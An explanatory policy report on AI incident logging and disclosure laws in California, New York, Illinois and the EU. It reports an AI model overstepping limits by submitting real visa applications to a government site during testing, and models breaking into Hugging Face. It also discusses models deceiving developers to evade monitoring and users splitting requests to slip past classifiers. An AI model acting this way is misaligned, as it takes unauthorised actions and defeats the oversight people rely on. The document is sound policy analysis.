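# Mandatory Logging and Incident Disclosure for Frontier AI Providers

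## Logs, flags, incidents and disclosure

Governments have begun to require AI providers, the companies that develop AI models and offer them to others, to keep logs and disclose incidents. Logs are records of what a provider's systems and their users did: prompts, outputs, the outside tools a model operated, times and account details. Disclosure means telling someone outside the company about an incident, an event in which an AI system caused harm or could have. The debate centers on "frontier" models, the most capable ones at any given time.

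Both duties are recent. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) counts four jurisdictions that had reporting mandates specific to general-purpose AI as of November 2025: China, the European Union, California and South Korea. New York and Illinois have since adopted frameworks modeled on California's. Other jurisdictions often have no rules on reporting serious incidents. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) records 105 findings on such rules: 27 provisions that impose or recommend some duty to report, and 78 confirmed absences.

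### The path of a single case

Suppose a man with a paid chatbot account spends three evenings getting a model to write a program to steal staff passwords from a regional hospital. His case goes through stages that providers describe in their own policies.

The provider's servers log the man's prompts and the code the model writes, but how long they keep them depends partly on him. Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, deletes a consumer's conversation from its back-end storage within 30 days of the user deleting it, according to its *How long do you store my data?* If an automated system has flagged the chat as a violation, the company keeps the text for up to two years and the system's scores for up to seven. So the man can delete his three evenings of chats, and the evidence will be lost unless the system flags them in time. In June 2026 Anthropic set a minimum for its strongest models.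 Under its *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, it keeps prompts and outputs for 30 days on every platform that offers those models.

The flag usually comes from a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories such as harmless and suspect. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists classifiers among its tools, along with reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares files with known ones. It also acknowledges that a message can look harmless alone and worrying only as part of a longer pattern. A man who asks for his program in small pieces may never be flagged, and then probably no employee ever reads the chat. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* explains that, in its work against child abuse, the company brings in human experts only when a classifier has flagged something. Outsiders can also report violations,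 but the hospital cannot see the man's chats.

It is hard to say how often automated monitoring misses incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. Those were production incidents, and the share for misuse could be much higher or lower.

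If the classifier does flag the exchange, a trained reviewer reads it in context. Perhaps the man wrote that the hospital had hired him to test its defenses. A reviewer who believes him closes the case, and a reviewer with a long queue has little time to question his claim. Making the classifier more sensitive would catch more cases like his but lengthen the queue, a trade-off that Sidhu and colleagues list as unsolved.

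A reviewer who does not believe him can have his account banned. OpenAI then looks for his other accounts and considers any appeal. For most banned users, OpenAI takes the matter no further and informs no one else. In this case, the hospital has heard nothing, and the man still has his half-finished program and can open an account with a competitor.

OpenAI investigates only a small group of cases more deeply, scoring the risk against structured criteria. It notifies the police when conversations point to "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The company decides whether stolen hospital passwords meet that test.

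A reporting duty therefore covers only the cases that reach this stage. California gives companies 15 days from discovery to report, but if the classifier missed the man, the company discovered nothing and the 15 days never begin. If the log no longer exists, an investigator who starts at the hospital with the stolen passwords cannot trace them back to the model. If there are logs but no reporting duty, the provider may hold two years of evidence that no outsider knows to ask for. This is why GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief, recommends that lawmakers specify what data developers must preserve as well as what they must report. For the same reason, any estimate of the share of incidents disclosed depends on the stage at which counting begins.

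### Misuse, and harm by the system itself

In the hospital case, a customer deliberately misused the model to get something harmful. The laws also cover events in which the system itself causes the problem. In 2026 Anthropic was testing a model on filling in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model went to the State Department's public website and submitted the real form instead. It did so 20 times in May and August, each time with an unfinished visa application, as Hoefer (2026) recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. The department processed none of the applications, and Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

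Nobody had asked for those applications, and there was no customer to ban. When a provider reports a customer's misuse, it has to weigh that person's privacy against the danger to others. When the provider's own model misbehaves, as here, a report gives evidence of a fault in its product, possibly to the body that can penalize it. A company that readily reports misuse might still stay silent about its model's failures, so a good record on misuse is weak evidence of candor about those failures.

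The type of incident also affects what a report should contain. Wei and Heim note that sharing information about safety hazards is essential to learning, whereas details of security holes, and perhaps of misuse, can help the next attacker. Some events are both safety and security incidents, such as when a user uses prompts to bypass a model's safeguards and the model then damages property. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, listed detected misuse as a separate category of incident that the UK government should hear about, with disinformation campaigns and biological weapons as examples. Legal definitions often depend on the severity of the harm instead, so they can easily exclude misuse by a customer who was banned before hurting anyone.

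### Four recipients

"Disclosure" can mean telling a regulator, the police, the affected party or the public. Telling one does not inform the others, and each can do something the others cannot. A regulator can compare reports from several companies and spot recurring weaknesses. The police can find the person responsible. An affected hospital can reset its passwords, which takes an afternoon and may be the most useful step of all. Public disclosure lets customers, researchers and rival developers learn from what happened.

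Reports to regulators tend not to become public. In California, critical safety incident reports are exempt from the Public Records Act, the state's freedom-of-information law. According to a digest of the bill on CalMatters, a news site, the exemption also covers employees' reports and companies' assessments of catastrophic risk. The state may pass an incident report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists risks to trade secrets and public safety among those officials must consider.

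The secrecy makes some sense, because an exact account of how the man got his password stealer would also show others how to get one. Companies may also report less if they expect competitors to read their reports. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on incidents involving AI agents, warns that worry over intellectual property leads to under-reporting. But secrecy means that a report filed in Sacramento doesn't help the hospital, or another provider whose model has the same flaw. According to GovAI, the public learned of the 2026 incidents with AI agents only from independent researchers, government evaluators, the AI firms and the companies that the agents had breached.

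### Why governments compel reports

The basic argument for mandatory logging and disclosure is that testing before release cannot anticipate everything a general-purpose model will do in use, and private companies hold most of the information about what happens afterwards. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) compares this with social media, where platforms had no duty to monitor or report harms and policymakers were largely unaware of them until a crisis came. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe the resulting dilemma: rules made too early may entrench the wrong policy, and waiting leaves people exposed to harm. They see California's law as partly a way to generate the missing evidence.

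Some companies report voluntarily, as the visa case shows, but experience in other industries is mixed. US railroads have a confidential system for reporting close calls, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined it. In medicine, Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 90% of the reports in the main database of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) come from manufacturers that are legally required to file them. They also cite a 2023 study by Kesari of US data breaches, which found that compulsory reporting to state attorneys general cut consumer complaints of identity theft by an average of 10.1%, possibly because it deterred careless practices. This is the closest evidence here to a measured benefit, but a data breach is much easier to define than an AI incident. Reporting happens after an incident, so it does not remove a hazard in advance, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*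 (2026) notes, though it can limit further harm and expose weak controls.

Near misses, incidents that could have caused harm but did not, matter because they are far more common than harmful incidents. In one hospital study, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Another estimate is that there are up to 300 near misses for every harmful event. A regulator that hears only about disasters has few cases to learn from, and can learn from them only after serious harm has occurred.

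Before TWA Flight 514 crashed in the 1970s, pilots had reported a danger to their own company, but there was no way to share the warning with other airlines (NASA, 2021). After the crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, agreed to pay for a shared reporting system. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began work on April 15, 1976. According to NASA's *CALLBACK*, the ASRS newsletter, the system's four principles are that it is voluntary, confidential, non-punitive and independent.

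AI has no widely adopted equivalent. GovAI wants the compulsory regimes to cover near misses, and *Deviant Machines* (2026) similarly calls for a count of the cases that developers contained as well as the failures. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* takes the industry's side, arguing that voluntary channels suit near misses better and that broad mandates would discourage companies from sharing early warnings. But the Forum's own channel has so far been a pilot among six member companies and does not yet include governments. Until it does, regulators may not see near misses that are left to voluntary sharing.

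### Seven design choices

A legislature that wants reports has to decide how to design the reporting system. In an earlier version of their paper, Wei and Heim (2025) studied nine safety-critical US industries and broke this decision into seven dimensions.

| Design choice | Options | Example from aviation or medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning from failures, or accountability for harm | ASRS exists for learning |
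| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, third parties, companies, employees, governments | Pilots, controllers, cabin crew and mechanics report to NASA |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | The FDA collects drug reactions and device malfunctions, which are safety incidents |
| Level of risk | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm event | ASRS accepts hazardous situations as well as unsafe occurrences |
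| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Hospitals must report severe incidents to state agencies |
| Anonymity of the reporter | Open, confidential or anonymous | NASA strips identifying details from ASRS reports |
| Action afterwards | Information sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | NASA passes safety information to the responsible authorities |

The hospital case illustrates the fourth row. A model that will write a password stealer if someone asks for it in small enough pieces is a hazard. Releasing the model to the public creates the situation. If the provider bans the man before he runs his program, that is a near miss, and if he gets the passwords, it is a harm event. A law that covers only harm events will produce no report when the provider's monitoring prevents the harm.

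The first row constrains most of the others. Few systems achieve both learning and accountability, because people do not volunteer their mistakes to someone who can fine them. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* reports that the FAA gave ASRS to NASA because it expected its own enforcement role to discourage pilots from reporting. A federal regulation, which NASA (2016) reproduces, bars the FAA from using the reports in enforcement, except in cases of accidents or crimes. ASRS has since received more than two million reports.

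Wei and Heim doubt this would carry over to AI, because developers compete hard and have been reluctant to share technical details, AI harms are spread across many industries, and the labor unions that help run some of the FAA's other programs barely exist in AI. Mandatory reporting can still be lenient, though. The European Union's aviation rules combine mandatory and voluntary reporting, remove names and take a non-punitive approach to reporters, and *Beyond Predictable Paths* suggests a similar approach for the EU's AI law.

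### Objections

The most obvious objection is cost. Stanford HAI answers that a reporting system can start small and needs no large new agency, but this addresses the government's costs better than the companies'. Reporting requirements should not duplicate each other, as some do in cybersecurity, where 22 US federal agencies run at least 45 of them. For severe incidents, Wei and Heim suggest a short first notice with details to follow, which would also spare companies from guessing at causes within days.

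Privacy is a harder problem, because the logs used to trace an incident contain users' conversations. Removing names gives limited protection, since attackers can sometimes recover identities from pseudonymized data. *Beyond Predictable Paths* proposes replacing narrative text with broad categories, which would leave out details an investigator might need.

A report can also become evidence in a lawsuit. Companies that fear this may deliberately write less down, so a disclosure duty could reduce the records it depends on. In a survey of healthcare providers that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from legal discovery. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* recommends safe harbors, rules that shield a company from liability arising from what it reports, and GovAI proposes piloting them. Under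 either proposal, it would still be hard to decide how much immunity a company should get for its own negligence.

The Frontier Model Forum mainly worries that if the definition of an incident is too broad, serious reports will get lost among trivial ones. This is a fair argument for precise thresholds, but vague thresholds can also produce too few reports. When US rules were unclear about which defect documents carmakers had to hand over, manufacturers told the regulator that the problems were not safety-related, and one of them later recalled its cars for those same problems.

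## State laws on critical safety incidents in California, New York and Illinois

Three US states have passed laws requiring the companies that train the largest AI models to report certain incidents, and all three set a high threshold for reporting. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on December 19, 2025, to take effect at the start of 2027. Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026, according to *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026).

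*Regulating the Frontier* (Bailey, 2026), a comparison published by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, finds the same elements in all three laws: transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in June 2025, but Hochul's amendments moved it closer to California's law, according to *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026). The consulting firm KPMG (2026) thinks the three laws could amount to a national standard while there is no federal one. Illinois differs most on outside checks, because its law requires third-party evaluation. Legislators in California and New York considered the same requirement but dropped it, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the think tank CSIS.

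### Who has to report

California's law covers two tiers of developer. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The total includes operations used to modify the model later. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would take about 116 days to reach this threshold. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Both tiers must report incidents, but only large developers must publish a safety framework, a document explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks.

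*The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) reports that California, New York and Illinois all set the threshold for the duty to publish a framework at $500 million in annual revenue. New York's legislature had originally chosen a different test, which was spending more than $100 million on computing.

The California and New York reporting duties apply only to companies that develop models. If a software firm builds a scheduling agent for clinics on another company's model and the agent injures a patient, the firm does not have to report the injury under either law. The model's developer might have to report it, but would first have to learn that it happened.

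### Four kinds of critical safety incident

The reportable event in California is a "critical safety incident". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a bill analysis for legislators, sets out four categories of these incidents.

| Category | What happens | Harm required |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of the weights | Someone without authorization accesses, changes or copies out the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | Death or bodily injury |
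| Catastrophic risk come true | A catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, leads to harm | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident |
| Loss of control | The developer loses control of the model | Death or bodily injury |
| Deception | The model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this | None, but the episode must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk |

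The figures in the second row come from the definition of catastrophic risk, which covers only harm that comes about through a model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The definition excludes information available elsewhere in a similar form, and a fall in share prices does not count as property damage.

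The resulting reporting threshold is uneven. A developer must report losing control of its model if that causes even one broken arm. But it need not report the theft of all of a leading model's weights if nobody is hurt. If the theft leads to an injury a year later in another country, the developer may never connect the two. An autonomous cyberattack that causes $900 million in damage but injures no one also need not be reported, unless the model deceived its developer in the process.

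Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53, which centers on disclosure, after Newsom vetoed his more demanding bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Amendments in September 2025, which the committee's analysis attributes to opposition concerns, narrowed SB 53 by limiting some categories of incident to those that result in harm. According to the San Francisco Public Press, a local news outlet, developers therefore have to report hacking only when someone is physically harmed. The amendments also dropped independent audits planned from 2030 and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million. At the time, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, and Anthropic supported it.

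The New York bill of June 2025 would have covered many more near misses. According to an earlier edition of Gluck's comparison, it covered a model acting without a user's request, the theft or escape of weights, a critical failure of controls, and unauthorized use of a model, if the event gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. This was a higher threshold than California's, but developers would have had to report the increased risk even if no such harm had occurred. Hochul's amendments then brought the act closer to California's.

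### Is a customer's misuse reportable?

The definition of a critical safety incident does not cover most misuse. The case of the man who wanted a hospital's staff passwords clearly falls outside it, because his provider banned him before he hurt anyone. The following table applies California's four categories to harder, invented cases.

| What the customer does | Reportable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
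| Gets a program to steal hospital passwords, and the provider bans him | No | No harm, and no category fits |
| Uses the program, and a patient dies when the hospital's systems fail | No | A single death counts only after a breach of the weights or a loss of control |
| Directs the model step by step through an extortion campaign that costs companies $2 billion | Probably not | A human supervised the attack |
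| Sets an agent loose, and with no supervision it does $2 billion of damage to power companies | Yes | A catastrophic risk has come true |
| Gets expert help with a pathogen, and the provider flags the chat before the customer makes anything | No | No harm has occurred |
| Gets the same help and kills 60 people | Yes | A catastrophic risk has come true |
| Tells a chatbot that he will shoot a named person tomorrow | No | No category fits |

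California therefore requires reports of customer misuse only after a catastrophe, and for cyberattacks only if the model acted largely alone. This excludes nearly all the chats a provider flags. The third row is the least certain, because a court would have to decide how much direction counts as "meaningful" oversight. If a gang approved an agent's plan once and then left it running for a week, a court could decide either way.

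The law's 24-hour rule for imminent risk of death or serious physical injury does not cover the last row. The rule applies only to critical safety incidents, and a threat typed into a chatbot is not one. Unless another law applies, the provider decides under its own policy whether to call the police.

The definition also excludes harm by the system itself when no one is injured. Anthropic's unplanned visa applications injured no one and did no catastrophic damage, so they would fall outside all four categories unless the model was deceiving its developer. A state official told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's models at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, "did not meet the threshold" either. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Wiener thinks it was a mistake that the narrower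 law did not cover the break-in.

### Deadlines, contents and recipients

A frontier developer in California has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (OES). The 15 days run from the developer "discovering the critical safety incident", according to the text of the reporting section reproduced by the legal site Counsel Stack. The committee's synopsis more loosely counts them from the incident itself, which can be much earlier.

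Suppose a developer learns on March 1 that its model escaped its control and interfered with a clinic's equipment, and learns on April 20 that this injured a patient. Because the injury is part of the definition of a critical safety incident, the developer could argue that it did not discover one until April 20. Its report would then be due on May 5, 65 days after it learned of the escape. A stricter regulator might reply that the developer should have asked the clinic sooner, but the section sets no deadline for finding out whether anyone was injured.

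New York's deadline is 72 hours. In the June 2025 bill, the period began when the developer learned of an incident, or of facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that one had occurred, so a company could not delay the deadline by declining to conclude that there had been an incident. The Illinois bill set a deadline of 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is a potentially imminent risk of death or serious physical harm, according to Developments Today's *Illinois is moving to set a state baseline for frontier model oversight*. Most leading models are available in all three states, so in practice a developer will have to assess a serious incident within 72 hours, regardless of California's deadline.

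California's own 24-hour rule requires the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, rather than OES. This can get the warning to someone able to act on it, which a filing with OES might not do.

The report can be very short. It must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it was associated with the developer's internal use of the model. It doesn't have to give the cause, the model's name, the number of people affected, or any logs. The developer may amend the report when it learns more. Wei and Heim suggest a brief first notice followed by details, but California requires only the notice.

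Developers and members of the public file reports through an online portal, which Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* presents under the name of the California Cybersecurity Integration Center. A hospital that suspected an AI model had played a part in a break-in could therefore file its own report. OES must review reports from developers, but it may choose whether to review those from the public. An outsider would also have to explain why the incident qualifies, and the developer has most of the evidence for that.

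SB 53 also protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the state attorney general about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. The September 2025 amendments removed contractors from this protection, so it would not cover contractors hired to review flagged chats. CSIS finds no comparable protection in the RAISE Act.

Neither of California's deadlines requires the developer to tell the affected party.

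A company in California that fails to report an incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general's office can seek, according to *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model*, a law firm's briefing by Kumayama, Levi and colleagues. The first draft of the law set the maximum at $10 million. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold for counting as large, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The law creates no new liability for the harm itself, though Kumayama and colleagues warn that other laws, such as the one on false advertising, may apply to what companies publish. New York's legislature wanted penalties of up to $30 million for repeat offenses, but Hochul's amendments lowered the maximum to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

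### What records the laws require

None of the three laws requires developers to keep usage logs. LaRoche calls this a forensic gap because the states require reports but do not prescribe what investigation must follow or what evidence a developer must preserve.

California sets only one express retention period. A developer that redacts part of a published framework or transparency report, for instance to protect a trade secret, must keep the unredacted version for five years. The New York bill of June 2025 would have required developers to keep the unredacted safety protocol for as long as the model was in use plus five years. It would also have required them to record information on their safety tests and retain it where reasonably possible. Test results can show what a developer knew about a model before release, but not what a particular customer did with it.

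A developer could therefore comply fully with SB 53 and still delete the chats that would reveal an incident. The law can require log retention only indirectly, because large developers must publish frameworks describing how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and must then follow them. If a company's framework promised to keep flagged conversations for two years, the company could be penalized for deleting them sooner. But each company chooses its own promises, and can withdraw one by publishing the revised framework with a justification within 30 days. Illinois's annual audits might encourage companies to keep logs, since auditors tend to ask for records, but an auditor who checks a company against its own framework will look only for the records the framework mentions.

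### Confidential reports and yearly summaries

SB 53 exempts reports from public-records law. Large developers also send OES summaries of the catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Within the government, OES must limit access to reports on internal use to staff with a specific need to know.

California may pass incident reports on to other parts of government but is not required to, and the law does not list other states, foreign regulators, rival developers or victims as recipients. New York may find it easier to share reports. Its amended act gives oversight to the Department of Financial Services, and Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes sending confidential reports to other states over a platform that financial regulators already use. If California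 and New York each received partial information about the same incident, they could use such a channel to combine it.

From January 1, 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report for the legislature and the governor with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed since its previous report. The report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

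For example, the first summary might count four incidents in 2026: three cases of deception by a model and one loss of control, with two of the four arising from internal use. Readers would learn roughly what kinds of incidents occur and that half of them began inside the companies. After several years, they could see whether the count was rising. That would be more than the public knows now, but the law doesn't guarantee it because it requires no breakdown by category.

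The same reader could not tell which companies or models were involved, whether the four reports came from four developers or one, whether they arrived on time, or whether they included a particular incident in the news. Anonymity is also hard to achieve with so few companies. If the press has covered only one loss of control that year, readers will guess which company was involved, and OES would have a reason to merge the categories and give only a total.

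A summary that counts zero incidents would be even harder to interpret. It could mean that nothing serious happened, that developers failed to detect what did, or that they detected many events and judged them all to be below the threshold. To distinguish these cases, the state would need to know how many events developers had examined and rejected, which SB 53 does not require them to report.

### OpenAI's request and the case for a narrow duty

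On August 21, 2026, a month after its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It was the first major AI company to call for changes to the law, according to Constantin (2026). OpenAI had lobbied against the bill a year earlier. In August 2025, it wrote to Newsom under the heading *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025). The law partly provides for such recognition. OES may designate a federal rule at least as strict as the state's, and developers can then follow the federal rule instead.

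The 2026 request had three parts. Developers would have to monitor models during training and evaluation for potentially serious incidents, which OpenAI defined as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. They would also have to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. The third part, which OpenAI's chief global affairs officer explained in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), would require prompt written notice to affected parties when a model under development or evaluation gets past another organization's security without authorization and materially accesses, alters or destroys its protected systems or confidential information.

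The notice would close the largest gap in the present law, because it goes to the victim and does not depend on anyone being injured. But it covers only models under development or evaluation, so the hospital would still not be told about the customer who used a released chatbot to write a password stealer. "Prompt" also sets no fixed deadline, and a developer might take it to mean after it has finished its own investigation.

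The request seems to have had little effect so far. On September 9 OpenAI was still arguing that companies "should be required" to give such notice. That day it endorsed four bills that California's legislature had passed, on independent safety assessors, AI auditors, children's use of companion chatbots and the screening of synthetic DNA orders. As OpenAI describes them, none of these bills widens the definition of a critical safety incident. In November, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues still wrote that California will need to ensure, among other things, that the government gets sufficient information on serious incidents.

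Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* argues for a narrow duty, partly because disclosure and incident reports leave room for experiment and let legislators base rules on demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical ones. Bailey likewise considers mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. Both arguments support reporting over licensing, but they give less support to a high threshold for reports. Legislators need to hear about demonstrated risks, such as a model breaking into another company's systems, before they can act on them.

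There is also a political argument for a narrow definition. CSIS observes that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that mirror what companies already do became law. By this reasoning, a broader definition in 2025 might have meant no law at all, which the veto of SB 1047 makes plausible. The argument for leaving the definition alone is weaker now that one of the largest developers has asked for more.

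Darren Kimura, who runs AI Squared, a company that sells AI control systems, objects to the cost of OpenAI's proposals. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), he accepts that the protections may be necessary but warns that they would push smaller developers to hire safety staff and buy monitoring technology, and could become a "moat" around established companies. OpenAI made much the same point to Newsom in 2025, writing that large firms can absorb such costs and "early-stage teams often cannot". The worry is reasonable for continuous monitoring, which OpenAI admits took substantial engineering work and delayed its research. It hardly applies to the written notice, because a company that already knows its model has broken into someone else's system only has to write to the system's owner.

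## Logging and incident reporting in EU and Chinese law

The European Union and China required incident reports before any US state did. Wei and Heim found that, as of July 2025, they were the only two jurisdictions to require them for general-purpose AI. Under the EU's AI Act, as under California's law, a report normally follows a harm, but the Act covers much smaller harms. Chinese rules go further and require a provider to report a customer's misuse even if nobody has been hurt.

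The AI Act sets separate duties for "high-risk" systems and for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A system is high-risk because of the job it does, such as sorting job applicants, scoring credit, running a water supply or acting as a safety component in a medical device. Models with systemic risk are the largest ones, whatever people use them for. The act presumes systemic risk once training has taken more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude fall into this category. The high-risk rules apply to them only if someone builds them into a system such as a hiring tool, so those rules don't cover the chats of the man who wanted a hospital's passwords.

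### Logs of high-risk systems

Article 12 of the EU AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people spot risks and substantial modifications, help the provider monitor the system after sale, and help the organization using the system monitor its operation.

The article lists no required log fields for most systems, so the provider decides which events are relevant. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list, where the log must show at least when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who checked the result. An investigator could use these records to reconstruct a wrongful match, while a hiring tool's log could lawfully contain much less.

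Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the act's term for organizations and professionals that use an AI system in their work. Other laws, especially data-protection law, can change this default. Banks keep the logs with the records that financial services law already requires.

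Both duties depend on who controls the logs. If a hiring tool runs on its vendor's servers, the employer may have no logs. An applicant who learns eight months later that software rejected her may find that the vendor has lawfully deleted the logs.

### Reports about high-risk systems

A provider of a high-risk system has to report any "serious incident". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the act, gives the definition: an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four kinds of harm. These are:

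- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU-law obligations meant to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A single death is enough, whereas California's catastrophic-risk category requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. California also has no counterpart to the third item, which could cover a hiring tool that systematically rejects women.

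The report goes to the market surveillance authority, a national product regulator, in the country where the incident happened. Some reports, chiefly those about systems built by the same company as the underlying model, go instead to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

Article 73, in the European Commission's edition, sets a general reporting deadline of 15 days, shortened to 10 for a death and two for an infrastructure disruption or a "widespread infringement" of EU law that protects individuals' interests. Within these limits, the provider must report immediately once it establishes a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one.

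The reporting period can start when the deployer becomes aware of the incident, which may be before the provider knows about it. Suppose a water company discovers on March 1 that an AI controller has irreparably damaged a treatment plant. The report is due by March 3, so the provider will miss the deadline if the water company takes three days to call. Article 26 therefore requires deployers to inform the provider immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. A deployer that cannot reach the provider takes over the duty to report.

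The provider may submit an incomplete first report. It must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes. This last rule preserves the system as evidence but does not require its logs to be kept longer. California has no equivalent rule. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures and must immediately notify the Commission. Article 73 does not require anyone to tell the injured person.

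Article 73 excludes some deaths because other laws already cover them. If an AI medical device kills a patient, its maker must report the death under medical-device law, and Article 73 adds only a duty to report breaches of fundamental rights.

Companies have complained about the wording. DLA Piper (2025) notes that many of the definition's terms are vague or undefined. The Commission was supposed to publish guidance by August 2, 2025, but issued a draft that September. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025) explains that the draft would require reports of rights violations only when they are significant and on a large scale, so unfairly rejecting one applicant would not count, though rejecting thousands might.

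Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multiagent AI Incidents* criticizes the draft for assuming that one system causes one failure. If two companies' electricity-trading agents each work as designed but together cause a blackout, each provider could argue that its system was not the cause. The draft also does not cover the separate duty on general-purpose models (European Commission, 2025), so the providers of the largest models cannot rely on it.

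### The duty on the largest models

The rule for providers of the largest models is much shorter. Under the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, they must "keep track of, document, and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. They report to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities.

The article sets no deadline in days and no retention period. It requires a file on each serious incident, but not the routine logs a provider would use to compile that file. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* therefore advises providers to keep records before an incident occurs, though EU data-protection law limits how much they can keep.

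Does a customer's misuse count? Recital 115, in the European Commission's edition, part of the act's explanatory preamble, refers to serious incidents that "the development or use of the model causes". Criminal use is still use. If the man runs his password stealer and a patient dies when the hospital's systems fail, the provider would probably have to report the death once it learned of the model's role. In California it would not. But if the provider bans him before he runs the program, Article 55 requires no report, because none of the four harms has occurred. A flag on an account is not a serious incident, however alarming the chat. (A different EU law requires hosting services to report suspected threats to life.)

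### What the Code of Practice adds

The missing deadlines are in the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which sets out how a provider can comply with the act. The ninth commitment in its safety and security chapter covers serious incidents, and the deadlines there largely follow Article 73, with one important addition.

| Type of harm | High-risk systems (Article 73) | Largest models (Code of Practice) |
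|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | Not listed | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | 15 days |

Under the Code, the reporting deadline starts when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved in the incident. Incidents with a five-day deadline include the theft of a model's weights. California requires a developer to report such a theft only if it leads to death or injury.

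According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compares AI companies' safety practices, signatories must follow an initial report with updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, then a final report within 60 days. They keep the related documents for at least five years.

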